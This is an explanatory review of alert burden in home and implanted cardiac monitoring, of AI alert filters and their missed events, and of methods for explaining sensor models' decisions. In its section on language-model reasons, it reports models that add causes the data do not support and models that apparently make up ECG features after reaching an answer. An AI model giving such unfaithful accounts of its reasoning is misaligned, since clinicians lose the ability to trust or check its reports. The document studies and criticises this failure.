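The number of alerts depends heavily on how often the devices take readings. *A Smartphone-Based Model of Care to Support Patients With Cardiac Disease* reports a pilot trial in which 81 patients sent readings from home, including blood pressure and weight. Of 23,401 transmissions, 585 (2.5%) set off an alert, and clinicians contacted the patient after 181 of these alerts (31%). The median response time was 5 hours, but some alerts waited much longer, which raised the mean to 12.5 hours.

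The home blood pressure programme in *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* produced far more alerts from the same kind of device. Over a year, 174 users took 30,184 measurements and set off 17,293 alerts. Software processed 13,647 automatically and left 3,646 for staff, or 21 per user over an average of 207 days. That is about one alert per user every ten days.

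Continuous monitoring raises many more alerts. Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, followed 98 people for a median of 71 hours after they left a Copenhagen hospital. About half had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The patients wore an ECG patch and a wrist oximeter, and a cuff measured their blood pressure every hour. Simple fixed limits triggered a median of 74 alerts per patient per day.

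The researchers then replayed the recordings with two sets of filters. The first set removed artefacts and reduced the median only to 67 alerts per patient-day. The second set also required a reading to stay abnormal for a minimum time, which was longer for milder abnormalities. An oxygen level of 92% had to last an hour before it raised an alert, 88% ten minutes, 85% five minutes and 80% one minute. This cut the median to 5. Most of the original alerts therefore came from brief or mild deviations in patients who were moving about and recovering, not from faulty signals.

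Sigvardt and colleagues also checked how the filters affected alerts before serious events. Three patients had such an event during monitoring or within a day of it. In the 24 hours beforehand, simple limits raised 17, 22 and 34 alerts for them. The filters reduced these to 0, 3 and 8, so one patient would have had no warning. Three cases are too few to estimate sensitivity. All three original counts were below the median of 74, so a nurse could not have identified these patients by the number of unfiltered alerts.

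Even 5 alerts per patient per day is a heavy load. At that rate, 50 patients would produce about 250 alerts a day, and probably more, because a few patients produced far more than the median. The alerts peaked around 7 p.m., when many clinics are closed.

Sigvardt and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Alcoceba-Herrero and colleagues in which 100 patients at home generated more than 60,000 alerts. The system classed 95% of them as technical and resolved them without staff, which still left around 3,000 for clinicians.

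These alerts burden patients too. *From wrist to heart* (2026) reviews studies of people who received an irregular-pulse notification from a watch. In the Apple Heart Study, more than half contacted a healthcare provider and over a third were advised to have more tests. Another study linked false watch alerts to lower confidence in managing long-term symptoms.

### How AI filters alerts from implanted heart monitors

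The best-measured attempt to cut alerts that need no action involves implantable cardiac monitors, also called loop recorders. Doctors use them to catch occasional rhythm problems, such as a pause in the heartbeat that makes someone faint. Because they record for years, they are an extreme case of the repeated-testing problem.

They also make predictable mistakes. Early extra beats, which are usually harmless, make the rhythm irregular and can look like atrial fibrillation. If a heartbeat's electrical spike is too small for the device to detect, the undetected beat can look like a pause. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Analyses reveal why false positives persist in AI-equipped implantable cardiac monitors* (2026) reports that 46.8% of pause alerts in one analysis were false for this reason.

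Medtronic, one of the main manufacturers, filters such alerts with software called AccuRhythm AI. When the monitor detects a possible episode, it sends the ECG to a cloud server, where neural networks trained on more than a million expert-labelled ECGs classify it. If they classify an episode of atrial fibrillation or a pause as false, the clinic never sees it. Certain episodes bypass the filter, including atrial fibrillation that lasts over an hour and episodes that coincide with symptoms.

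Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, examined how the AI filter affected clinics. They used records from Octagos Health, a company that screens device transmissions for 140 US clinics. Between July 2022 and April 2024, 6,109 of its patients had Medtronic's LINQ II monitor with the AI filter, and 13,211 had other monitors without it. The researchers counted an alert as non-actionable if Octagos dismissed it instead of forwarding it to a clinician. These included false alerts and true ones that added no new information, such as a known arrhythmia in a patient already taking the right medicine.

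In a clinic with 600 patients, the monitors would produce 5,078 non-actionable alerts a year without the filter and 2,110 with it, a reduction of 58.5%. Katapadi and colleagues converted this into staff time using a study by Seiler and colleagues (2021), which timed clinic staff and found that a non-actionable alert took 11.3 minutes. At that rate, the clinic would spend 397 hours a year on these alerts instead of 956, saving almost 11 hours a week, worth $29,470 a year.

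Nobody timed the staff in these 140 clinics, so the saving is a projection. The study also compared different patients with different devices, without adjusting for age, diagnosis or anything else. The reduction was 50% against Medtronic's own older monitors and 73% against Boston Scientific's, so the overall figure depends partly on which monitors were compared. Medtronic paid the paper's open-access fee and employs two of its authors, and two others own shares in Octagos.

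A second study shows how much the definition matters. In *Accuracy of implantable loop recorders* (2026), Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues had doctors review 25,826 alerts from 1,140 patients and judge whether each was true.

| Monitor | Share of alerts that were true (Kamsani and colleagues) | Non-actionable alerts per patient per year (Katapadi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Scientific | 73% | 13.2 |
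| Medtronic LINQ II with AI filter | 56% | 3.5 |
| Abbott | 51% | 7.5 |
| Biotronik | 23% | 7.1 |

Boston Scientific's monitors had the most accurate alerts in one study and the most non-actionable alerts in another. The studies followed different patients, but both results can be right, because a monitor that correctly reports the same known atrial fibrillation every day is accurate and still wastes the clinic's time. Medtronic's filter doesn't cover every type of alert. Of its monitors' alerts, 36% of those for slow heart rhythms and 29% of those for fast ones were true.

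The filter was less effective in Scotland. Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, followed 445 patients at four hospitals before and after the health service switched it on, so each patient served as their own comparison. Alerts fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. The AI suppressed 1,007 alerts, which explains only part of the 1,752 drop. Those 1,007 were 29% of the alerts staff would otherwise have seen in the second period. At one hospital, alerts rose from 112 to 147.

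The dates in the Scottish study are also hard to reconcile. The paper describes 12 months of monitoring before the 25 May 2025 switch-on and 12 months after it, but it was published on 22 April 2026. The second period can have lasted 11 months at most, and a shorter period would make the fall look bigger.

Adjusting a few patients' devices is simpler and might save as much time. In Scotland, 7% of patients, about 30 people, generated more than 90% of the alerts, so adjusting their devices could remove most of the work. Arabia, Calvi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence*, found that all the false alerts left after filtering came from patients with a weak heartbeat signal. For them, the position of the device may matter more than better software.

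### True events that a filter hides

Neither Katapadi and colleagues nor the Scottish team measured how many real events the filter hid. The outcome Katapadi and colleagues chose could not have captured these events, because an episode that the AI wrongly suppressed, such as a dangerous pause, never reached Octagos and so was not counted.

In earlier validation tests summarised by Katapadi and colleagues, the filter removed 88.2% of false atrial fibrillation alerts and kept 99.2% of the true ones. For pauses, it removed 97.4% of the false alerts and kept all the true ones. These percentages cover only episodes the monitor had detected, so they leave out any it missed.

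A filter from another company, Implicity, had a similar loss rate. In *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, the filter dismissed 215 of 283 false episodes and wrongly dismissed 7 of 516 real ones, or about one real episode for every 31 false ones.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 16 reports to the FDA that Medtronic's AI-assisted monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic said that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one real event. Such reports are often incomplete, and they can't show how common misses are, partly because a clinic is unlikely to report an episode it never saw.

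When clinics apply several filters in sequence, the true episodes missed by each filter add up. Hodson (2026) reports in *Implicity ILR ECG Analyzer Receives FDA Clearance* that in July 2026 the FDA cleared a new version of Implicity's software that screens the alerts remaining after the manufacturers' own filters. If one filter keeps 99.2% of true episodes and the next keeps 98.6%, and their errors are independent, together they keep 97.8%. Katapadi and colleagues warn that too many layers of filtering may reduce sensitivity.

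Software can also label a doubtful episode and leave it in the list, as Biotronik's SmartECG does, so that the clinician can overrule the label. Reddy, Danford and Kutty (2025), in *Silencing the Monitor That Cried Wolf*, object that this would lose most of the time that filtering saves. They want a study of whether clinicians classify recordings more accurately when the AI has removed the non-actionable alerts. If so, the gain in accuracy could outweigh the loss of the few real episodes that the filter hides.

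A clinic could keep most of the saving and still check for missed events by reviewing a random sample of the hidden episodes. In the Implicity study, 7 of the 222 episodes that the software dismissed, excluding artefacts, were real. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain about three real episodes. If staff checked 300 and found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the hidden episodes were real.

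## How can a model's reading of a sensor signal be explained?

Someone who checks an alert, or a sample of the episodes that a filter hid, needs to know what in the signal led to the software's decision. The reason is clear when the software uses a fixed limit, but even a neural network's developers can't tell from its learned weights why it raised an alert.

*Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers explain models that use wearable sensors. Some models have an explanation built in. This tends to make the explanation more faithful to what the model used, but it restricts how developers can design the model. Most researchers instead analyse a finished model from outside, which they call post-hoc explanation. An explanation can cover one output, such as a single alert, or the model's behaviour across many patients.

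### Dividing a risk score among the readings

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. In a monitoring model, they divide the change in the risk score among the readings in the same way.

Suppose a model gives a typical heart failure patient a risk of 10% and today's patient 50%. Three of today's readings are unusual: weight is up, resting pulse is up and the step count is down. The software runs the model on every combination of these readings and puts typical values in place of the ones it leaves out. These scores are invented:

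| Today's readings given to the model | Risk score |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Weight | 20% |
| Pulse | 15% |
| Steps | 10% |
| Weight and pulse | 40% |
| Weight and steps | 25% |
| Pulse and steps | 20% |
| All three | 50% |

The Shapley value of reading *i* is its average contribution over every order in which the readings could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

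Here n is the number of readings, S is a group of readings that leaves out *i*, v(S) is the score when the model receives only that group, and the sum runs over all such groups. Adding weight raises the score by 10 points when the model has no other reading, by 25 when it already has pulse, by 15 when it has steps and by 30 when it has both. Weight's share is therefore (1/3 × 10) + (1/6 × 25) + (1/6 × 15) + (1/3 × 30) = 20 points. Pulse gets 15 points and steps 5, and the three shares add up to the 40-point difference between the typical patient's score and this patient's.

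A nurse might see this as three bars on a chart. The bars don't show that weight and pulse together raise the score by 30 points, twice what they add separately. They also describe the model, not the patient's body, so a large bar for weight doesn't prove that fluid is the problem.

Calculating the shares exactly takes eight runs of the model for three readings, but more than a million for 20. SHAP, the most common software for this, therefore estimates the shares. Raw signals cause another difficulty. *UniCoMTE* (2025), on explaining ECG models, describes how SHAP scores every time sample in every lead (one electrical view of the heart). A ten-second hospital ECG with 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second, would get 60,000 scores.

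LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) produces similar scores by a different method. It makes many altered copies of one recording, for example by blanking out stretches, and runs the model on each. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, and a penalty keeps the number of terms small. The weights in the sum are the explanation, and they apply only to recordings similar to this one.

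Kundu and colleagues describe a LIME analysis of a motion-sensor model that recognised seven activities with about 98.7% accuracy. Sensor angle and a feature called time consistently influenced the model's decisions, while acceleration mattered less. Time shouldn't reveal whether someone is walking or jogging unless, for instance, the participants did the activities in a fixed order. An explanation like this gives a developer good reason to check the data.

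### Colouring the important moments

Saliency methods score each point on a trace and usually display the scores as colours. Many of them start from the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if one point moved slightly up or down. A single backward pass through the network calculates the gradient for every point.

Several methods then multiply the gradient by the height of the signal at that point, which favours the tall parts of the trace. Suppose the main spike of a heartbeat is 1 millivolt high and has a gradient of 0.1, while the nearly flat stretch after it, called the ST segment, is 0.1 millivolts high and has a gradient of 0.5. The products are 0.10 for the spike and 0.05 for the ST segment, so the map colours the spike more strongly even though the output is five times as sensitive to the ST segment. Doctors check the ST segment for signs of ischaemia,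 a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, so the map would draw their attention to the wrong part of the trace.

Other saliency methods differ in how they trace the output back to the signal. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the input changes step by step from a baseline, often a flat line, to the real recording. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the parts of the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the signal. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the activity inside the network.

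### When no single moment is the cause

A heat map can work well on a photograph because the cause of the model's reading is often in a specific part of the picture, and anyone can see what is there. In a sensor signal, the cause may be a pattern that can't be pinned to a specific part of the signal.

Saliency maps are hard to interpret when a diagnosis depends on timing, as with atrial fibrillation, which doctors recognise partly by the irregular timing of the beats. If four successive gaps between beats are 0.62, 0.94, 0.71 and 1.08 seconds, each gap could be normal in a healthy person, and only the series as a whole is irregular. A saliency map will probably colour the beats, so the reader can't tell whether their height, shape or timing mattered.

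Trends and variability cause the same problem. When a patient gains 0.2 kg a day for a month, no single weight is the reason for concern. A pulse that hardly varies from beat to beat can be a warning sign in some conditions, but the lack of variation isn't located at any one beat. Kuschel and colleagues argue that saliency methods show which region is important but not why, or whether it matters alone or in combination with another region. A map that marks several sensors at once also doesn't show how they relate.

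Frequency-based explanations, which split the signal into frequency bands and score those instead of moments in time, handle rhythms better. For the walking patient in the earlier example, such an explanation could show that the model relied on the band at the step rate and not the one at the pulse rate.

But a frequency band needs interpretation too. Kuschel and colleagues note that its meaning depends heavily on the sensor, and that the approach works only where people have an interpretable set of bands. Irregular rhythms are hard to explain this way because their energy spreads over many bands, and a slow trend is lost in the lowest one.

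### Concepts and counterfactuals

A concept bottleneck model has an explanation built in. One part of the network turns the signals into concepts that a clinician already uses, such as "raised resting heart rate" or "less active than usual". Another part calculates the output from those concepts alone. A nurse who learned that the patient had just climbed the stairs could correct the heart-rate concept and see how the output changed.

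Kuschel and colleagues list three drawbacks. Someone has to label the training data with the concepts, developers can't change the concepts afterwards without retraining, and accuracy can fall because information that doesn't fit the concepts never reaches the output. Another method, concept activation vectors, works on a model that is already trained. Researchers collect examples of a concept and measure how the network responds to them. This needs fewer labels, but the examples must represent the concept well, and the method assumes that a simple boundary inside the network separates the concept from everything else.

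A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "if the weight had been 1.2 kg lower, the system would not have raised an alert". These explanations can be short, and they are close to how people ask for reasons. *UniCoMTE* changes whole stretches of an ECG in particular leads, and for most recordings, changing only two leads was enough to switch the model's diagnosis. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP scores to build similarly small counterfactuals.

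The weakness is that many different changes could change the output. A lower weight might have prevented the alert, but so might a slower pulse, and software that shows only one leaves out the other. The changed signal may also be impossible in a real body, such as a fast walk with no rise in pulse.

### Breaking a signal into components

Kuschel and colleagues tried to explain a model's output in clinical terms without retraining the model or limiting its input. They split the signal into meaningful parts, then looked for the smallest set of parts that still gave nearly the same output.

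The function F that splits the recording x into components has to be invertible, so that F⁻¹(F(x)) = x and the original signal can be rebuilt exactly. This rules out ordinary summary statistics, because nobody can rebuild a heart-rate trace from one number for its variability. The researchers therefore use the full series of changes between successive beat intervals as the variability component.

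For heart rate, the other component is how far the average lies above or below a baseline. Movement has three components: its average level, ordinary activity and sudden outliers. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, also has three: its average level, slow changes and quick spikes. The three for skin temperature are its average level, its rises and its falls. This gives 11 components in all.

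Each component gets a weight between 0 and 1. The software multiplies each component by its weight, rebuilds a signal and runs the original model on it. At the start every weight is 1, so the rebuilt signal equals the recording. The software then adjusts the weights to make a loss, a number that measures how poor the current solution is, as small as possible. The loss has two terms:

- The weight term is the average of the weights. It pushes every component towards zero.
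- The degradation term limits the damage. It is zero as long as the model's output stays within a set distance of the original output. Beyond that bound, it equals the excess multiplied by a penalty.

In an invented example with four components, the loss is the average component weight plus 10 times any change in the model's output beyond a bound of 0.05. Weights of 1, 0, 0.8 and 0 average 0.45. If the output changes by 0.04, it is within the bound, so the loss is 0.45. Dropping the third component as well lowers the average weight to 0.25, but the output changes by 0.21, which is 0.16 over the bound. The penalty adds 1.6 and the loss rises to 1.85, so the third component stays. The explanation is that the model's output depended on the first and third components.

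The number of components in the explanation depends partly on the bound. Kuschel and colleagues used a stricter bound of 0.01 and a penalty of 25. With those settings, the weights 1, 0, 0.8 and 0 would give a loss of 0.45 + 25 × 0.03 = 1.20. Keeping all four components at full weight gives a lower loss, 1.00, so the software would restore some of the dropped components.

The method also needs a baseline component, which has no weight and always stays in the signal. The baseline is the average of the training data, so removing a pulse component does not set the pulse to zero. If that average is 75 beats a minute and the patient's pulse averages 92, the "average above baseline" component is 17. Removing it leaves a pulse around 75, which a real patient could have.

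Because the software searches for a small set of components, it may be able to drop either of two that carry the same information. A weight of zero therefore shows that the model could work without a component, but doesn't prove that the model didn't use it.

### Results on movement and seizures

Kuschel and colleagues tested the method on wristband recordings. In one task, a model had to tell whether 14 people were lying down or stepping without accelerometer data, which would have made the task trivial. The model received the raw signals and was right 99.0% of the time. A network that received summary statistics and was explained with SHAP reached 95.4%, and a linear model that used only the average of each component reached 81.1%. The component method gave the most weight to average heart rate, as one would expect.

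The harder task was detecting convulsive seizures, using recordings of 61 seizures in 37 patients at Boston Children's Hospital. The raw-signal model was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the summary-statistics network and 63.6% for the linear model. These gains came from using the full signal, not from the explanation method, which allowed the model's output to still be described in clinical terms. Half of the test windows contained seizures, which are far rarer at home, so these accuracies give little idea of how many alerts would be false.

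Across all patients, the explanations gave the largest weights to sudden outlier movements, average heart rate and the level of skin conductance. All three fit what doctors know about convulsive seizures. Average skin temperature also had some weight, although it has no established link with seizures. Kuschel and colleagues suspect a quirk of the recordings, perhaps blankets covering patients' wrists. A developer could investigate this before the model is used on patients at home.

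The method can also help with false alerts. In one window without a seizure, the patient's heart rate climbed from 95 to 112 and the wristband recorded two bursts of movement. The model flagged a seizure, and the explanation pointed to heart rate and movement, including outliers. These signs would also fit ordinary exertion, which a carer could check with a phone call.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

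An explanation that mentions heart rate and movement can look right without accurately describing how the model read the signal. Nobody can observe a network's reasons directly, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

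Researchers usually test an explanation of a sensor model's output by deleting the parts of the signal that the explanation ranks highest and running the model again. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a window contains a seizure. If deleting the top-ranked tenth of the signal cuts its confidence to 50%, while deleting a random tenth cuts it to 85%, the top-ranked part contains something the model uses. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), which explains models of brain recordings, deletes more and more of the signal and plots the model's confidence, which falls more steeply when the ranking is better.

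*Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026), on a model that estimates the pulse from video of a person, points out that deleting parts one after another makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single part, because each deletion comes on top of all the earlier ones. It instead deletes each group of parts separately and checks whether the groups that the explanation ranks higher also have more effect. *EEG-Xplain* adds a similar check with single parts.

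Kuschel and colleagues counted how often removing the top-ranked components or features reversed the model's decision. In the lying-or-stepping task, removing the top component reversed 51.2% of decisions, which left the model no better than chance. In the seizure task, it reversed only 9.7%, and removing the top six reversed 38.2%. When SHAP ranked the features of the summary-statistics network, removing the top feature alone reversed 36.1%. Kuschel and colleagues conclude that their seizure model relies on many components together, but a poor ranking of the components could give the same result.

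The reverse test removed only the components that the explanation had marked as unimportant. This changed 0.2% of decisions in the lying-or-stepping task and none in the seizure task. That is weak evidence for the explanation, because the method sets its weights to keep the output nearly the same.

The larger problem with deletion is that something has to replace the deleted data. Suppose a model flags patients who have stopped moving, and a researcher "deletes" movement data by setting it to zero. A still patient's signal hardly changes, so movement appears unimportant even though the lack of it was the only reason for the alert. An active patient's signal now looks like a collapsed patient's, so the score jumps. The run of zeros may also change the output simply because it is unfamiliar to the model.

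Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked deletion tests against a known answer. They generated random noise signals and hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a known place in each. The signals came in two types, which differed only in the pattern's height or length. They trained networks to tell the types apart and applied three attribution methods. They scored each explanation both on how well it located the pattern and with a deletion test that replaced points with zeros or noise.

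The two scores often conflicted. The location score was better for explanations of the type with the taller or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, while the deletion score was better for the other type in six of the eight. The correlation between the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a good deletion score was little evidence that the explanation had found the pattern. Baer and colleagues add that a network may legitimately use only part of a pattern, such as its edge. In that case, an explanation could miss most of the pattern and still be faithful.

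An earlier paper by the same group, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), found that the best way to replace deleted points differed between datasets and between models. A team that tests explanations for a monitoring system should therefore try several replacements and report the results separately for patients who did and didn't set off an alert. An average over both groups could hide explanations that fail for one.

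Small studies also make these tests look more certain than they are. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) evaluated explanations of ECG models beat by beat, but beats from the same person are similar. When the researchers accounted for this by using each person, rather than each beat, as the unit of analysis, the margins of error for faithfulness became much wider.

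### Methods that disagree

Reliable attribution methods would roughly agree about the same model. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 gradient-based methods to networks that each detected one heart condition from an ECG. For each condition, medical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat doctors should examine. The researchers added up each method's importance scores over many heartbeats and measured what share fell in that part.

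| Method | Heart block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 50% | 5% | 97% | 94% |
| LRP, with the signal's height replaced by its sign | 71% | 64% | 87% | 75% |
| Integrated gradients | 28% | 29% | 96% | 81% |
| DeepSHAP (a SHAP version for neural networks) | 58% | 15% | 91% | 94% |
| Random scores | 34% | 38% | 32% | 32% |

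In the two bundle branch blocks, the electrical signal reaches one side of the heart late, which changes the shape of the tall main spike. Almost any explanation method that favours tall parts of the trace does well on these conditions. Heart block and ischaemia show up in low, nearly flat stretches, where several popular methods did worse than random scores. Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance for at least one condition.

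The network alone can't account for the mismatch. On the same network and the same recordings, ordinary LRP put 4.6% of the importance on the ST segment, while the version that uses only the sign of the signal put 63.8% there, so at least one must be wrong about what the network used. Gumpfer and colleagues do not claim that the sign version is faithful, because they measured agreement with guidelines and never tested what the network relied on. If a network had learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation would disagree with the guidelines.

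Agreement with experts can therefore be misleading. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) cites a study in which SHAP and LIME agreed strongly with the features that cardiologists use for conduction disorders. The table suggests that some methods can reach such agreement easily, at least where the disorder changes the tall spike. Gumpfer and colleagues used hospital recordings and a single type of network, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a chest patch. But a developer who checks a few heat maps by eye would probably miss such a bias on any device.

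The same method can also give different explanations for nearly identical inputs. The study of colour encoding measures stability by slightly disturbing the input and comparing the explanations before and after. LIME can be unstable because sensor readings often rise and fall together. When two channels on a wristband do this, LIME can attribute the prediction to either one, and a small change in its random copies of the input can shift the attribution. Kundu and colleagues describe this problem in studies of both brain recordings and motion sensors. A nurse who saw the same kind of alert attributed to "arm angle" on Monday and "arm rotation" on Tuesday might think that the patient had changed.

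### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can describe sensor data in a sentence, which is easier to read than a heat map or a row of bars. It may work from the raw signal, from summary numbers or from the output of another model. The sentence can be wrong about the data, or it can misstate what led to the answer.

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unsupported claims in language models' explanations of sensor data. They asked each of three small language models to explain days when college students had moved, slept or felt differently than usual, and collected 14,922 explanations. Another language model checked each explanation for 16 kinds of overreach, and people validated its judgments. When the request was open-ended, the average explanation contained slightly more than two of the 16 kinds.

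The models usually described the unusual day correctly but then added a cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal, that the data didn't establish. Telling them to stay within the evidence cut the average score, where lower is better, by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset. One model improved by about 60% and another by as little as 6%. Giving the models more data didn't reliably help, partly because they could use each extra detail to support another unfounded explanation. Cautious wording didn't solve the problem either, because "may reflect fatigue" still introduces fatigue when nothing in the data points to it. If a patient's watch is off, a sentence about fatigue could replace the more useful fact that nobody knows how much the patient moved.

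*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can support a diagnosis with evidence from the recording, using more than 6,400 cases across 17 diagnoses. For each finding that a diagnosis requires, the model must choose the right criterion, decide whether the ECG meets it, point to the place or measurement that shows this, and decide whether there is now enough evidence. The best models completed every step correctly in about 7% of cases. Two physicians did so in 51% to 76% of a sample of the same cases.

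One test checked whether models' reasoning steps depended on the ECG by withholding it or substituting another patient's. Without the ECG, ECG-R1, a model built for ECGs, fell from 86% correct diagnoses to 50%, the level expected from guessing, so its diagnoses did depend on the recording. But it still completed an average of 1.51 of the four reasoning steps per finding, compared with 1.79 when it had the recording. Across the three models tested, progress through the steps stayed at 72% to 91% of its normal level with no ECG or with another patient's. Much of the apparent reasoning therefore came from medical knowledge and not from the patient's signal.

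Oh and colleagues trace this to how developers train such models. Many learn from explanations that another language model wrote after seeing the diagnosis but not the ECG, so they learn to recite the textbook description of a diagnosis. The test is limited because it used clear-cut cases and mostly multiple-choice questions, and the models date from early 2026 or before.

Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, separate perception (whether the signal has the features that the model's explanation describes) from deduction (whether those features support the diagnosis). Models built for sensor signals did well on perception but lacked medical knowledge. General-purpose models from the leading companies did well on deduction but seemed to make up signal features after reaching an answer.

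Xu and colleagues use software to check whether a model's explanation matches the recording, which could be useful in a monitoring programme. Another language model splits the explanation into single findings, such as "the gaps between beats are irregular", and writes a short program to test each one on the recording. The checker confirmed 83% of the findings in cardiologists' notes. When the researchers reversed the descriptions, for example from a raised ST segment to a lowered one, only 12% of the notes passed in full. Errors in the tool that marks out the parts of the heartbeat caused most of the wrong rejections.

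Such a check can show that a statement about the signal is true, but the model may not have used that fact in its decision. One way to reduce this problem is to have a separate attribution method find what influenced the decision and use the language model only to put the result into words. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) takes this approach for predictions about dementia, and also splits the text into single claims and checks each one. Any fault in the attribution carries over into the text, but a person can compare the two.

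*TRACE-TS* (Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution only during training. Attribution scores show which parts of a movement signal mattered to a separate classifier, and a small language model learns to write reasons that cite those parts. The language model recognised activities with 84.4% accuracy on average over seven wearable datasets, the best of the methods compared. In use, it produces the activity and the reasons together without calculating attribution, which is fast. But because the model has learned to write these reasons, a programme that used it would still need to change the cited part of the signal and see whether the answer changed.

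### What explanations cost on a small device

Post-hoc methods explain a prediction after the model has made it. *ApproXAI* (2025) warns that the extra computing, energy and time they need make them less suitable for low-power devices that must respond immediately.

Counting model runs gives a rough estimate of how much compute an explanation needs. A gradient map needs one run and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as another run. The component method of Kuschel and colleagues adjusts its weights 200 times, with a run and a backward pass each time, so one explanation takes the equivalent of about 400 runs. Exact Shapley values for the same 11 components would need 2,048 runs, one for each combination.

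Their seizure model examined 60-second windows that started every 30 seconds, which would come to 2,880 windows a day. Explaining every window would take more than a million model runs. If the system raised five alerts a day and explained only those, the explanations would take about 2,000 runs, fewer than the 2,880 needed for detection. The hidden episodes would have no explanation, but the software could produce one later for any that staff choose to review, if it kept the signal.

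Few studies have measured the resources that explanations use on real wearables. De Jesus, Dolenkei and colleagues, in *Bridging Efficiency and Interpretability*, reviewed explainable AI for medical monitoring on small devices, but compared only three studies in detail. According to their summary, SHAP was too slow for real-time use in an arrhythmia detector on limited hardware, and Grad-CAM was resource-intensive in a cardiac wearable. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) measured how much time different explanations added, but on batches of images in a test environment, not on the intended small chip.

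The simplest solution is to send the signal behind each alert to a server and calculate the explanation there. At 32 readings a second from four sensors, a 60-second window holds 7,680 numbers, a tiny part of the data that a chest patch records in a day. Sending the signal requires a connection, but so does sending the alert. The server also has to run the same version of the model as the device. Developers often shrink a model to fit a watch, and the full-size original could produce a different result from the same signal, so its explanation might not apply to the watch's alert.

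## Do explanations help clinicians and patients judge an alert?

Researchers have to study people, not just test the model, to find out whether an explanation helps a nurse decide whether to phone a patient. Most of these studies have taken place in hospitals or used written cases, and many have only asked clinicians for their opinions.

### What clinicians ask for

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Half had more than 20 years of experience, but none had used an AI-driven decision tool.

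The clinicians looked at a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, they saw the last 24 hours of vital signs and explanations from two different methods, each listing the three factors that most influenced the prediction. For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that triggered the warning first, while the other left it out. For the other patient, both methods listed that vital sign but ranked it differently. The model's prediction was correct for both patients.

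The disagreement didn't much bother the clinicians, who planned to examine the patient anyway. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and 12 said they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. Ten wanted explanations to show useful data, such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure, rather than facts they already knew, such as length of stay. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses included. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or how it might be biased. Some thought junior staff would need explanations most.

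Heart specialists gave similar answers about a tool for patients at home. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist three explanations of one patient's risk score. The tool is meant for a skin patch that measures blood chemistry continuously, but the patch isn't ready, so the researchers trained the model on routine laboratory tests. Twelve of the 15 ranked a SHAP bar chart first, though seven participants found its values unclear. One cardiologist said a risk of 83% meant little alone, but a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient at once.

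*An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (She, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 23 cardiologists in Japan on a tool that uses ECGs to predict whether atrial fibrillation will return after treatment. The cardiologists liked highlighted ECG features, comparisons with the patient's past and with similar patients, and explanations based on established ECG principles. They rejected designs that showed only part of the trace. The study measured how much they liked using the tool, so it can't show whether their decisions improved.

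### A fitting reason for a wrong alert

Rahman and colleagues conclude that disagreement between explanations isn't a problem in itself, as long as the explanations fit the clinician's reasoning. Such explanations are plausible, but they may not reflect how the model reached its prediction. Both predictions in the study were correct, so the clinicians never saw a convincing explanation for a false alert. Rahman and colleagues call for research on cases where the tool's prediction is plausible but conflicts with what clinicians expect.

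A watch that counts footsteps as a fast pulse, as with the walking patient, would give a nurse a convincing reason for a false alert. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox" and warns that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create unearned trust in the system.

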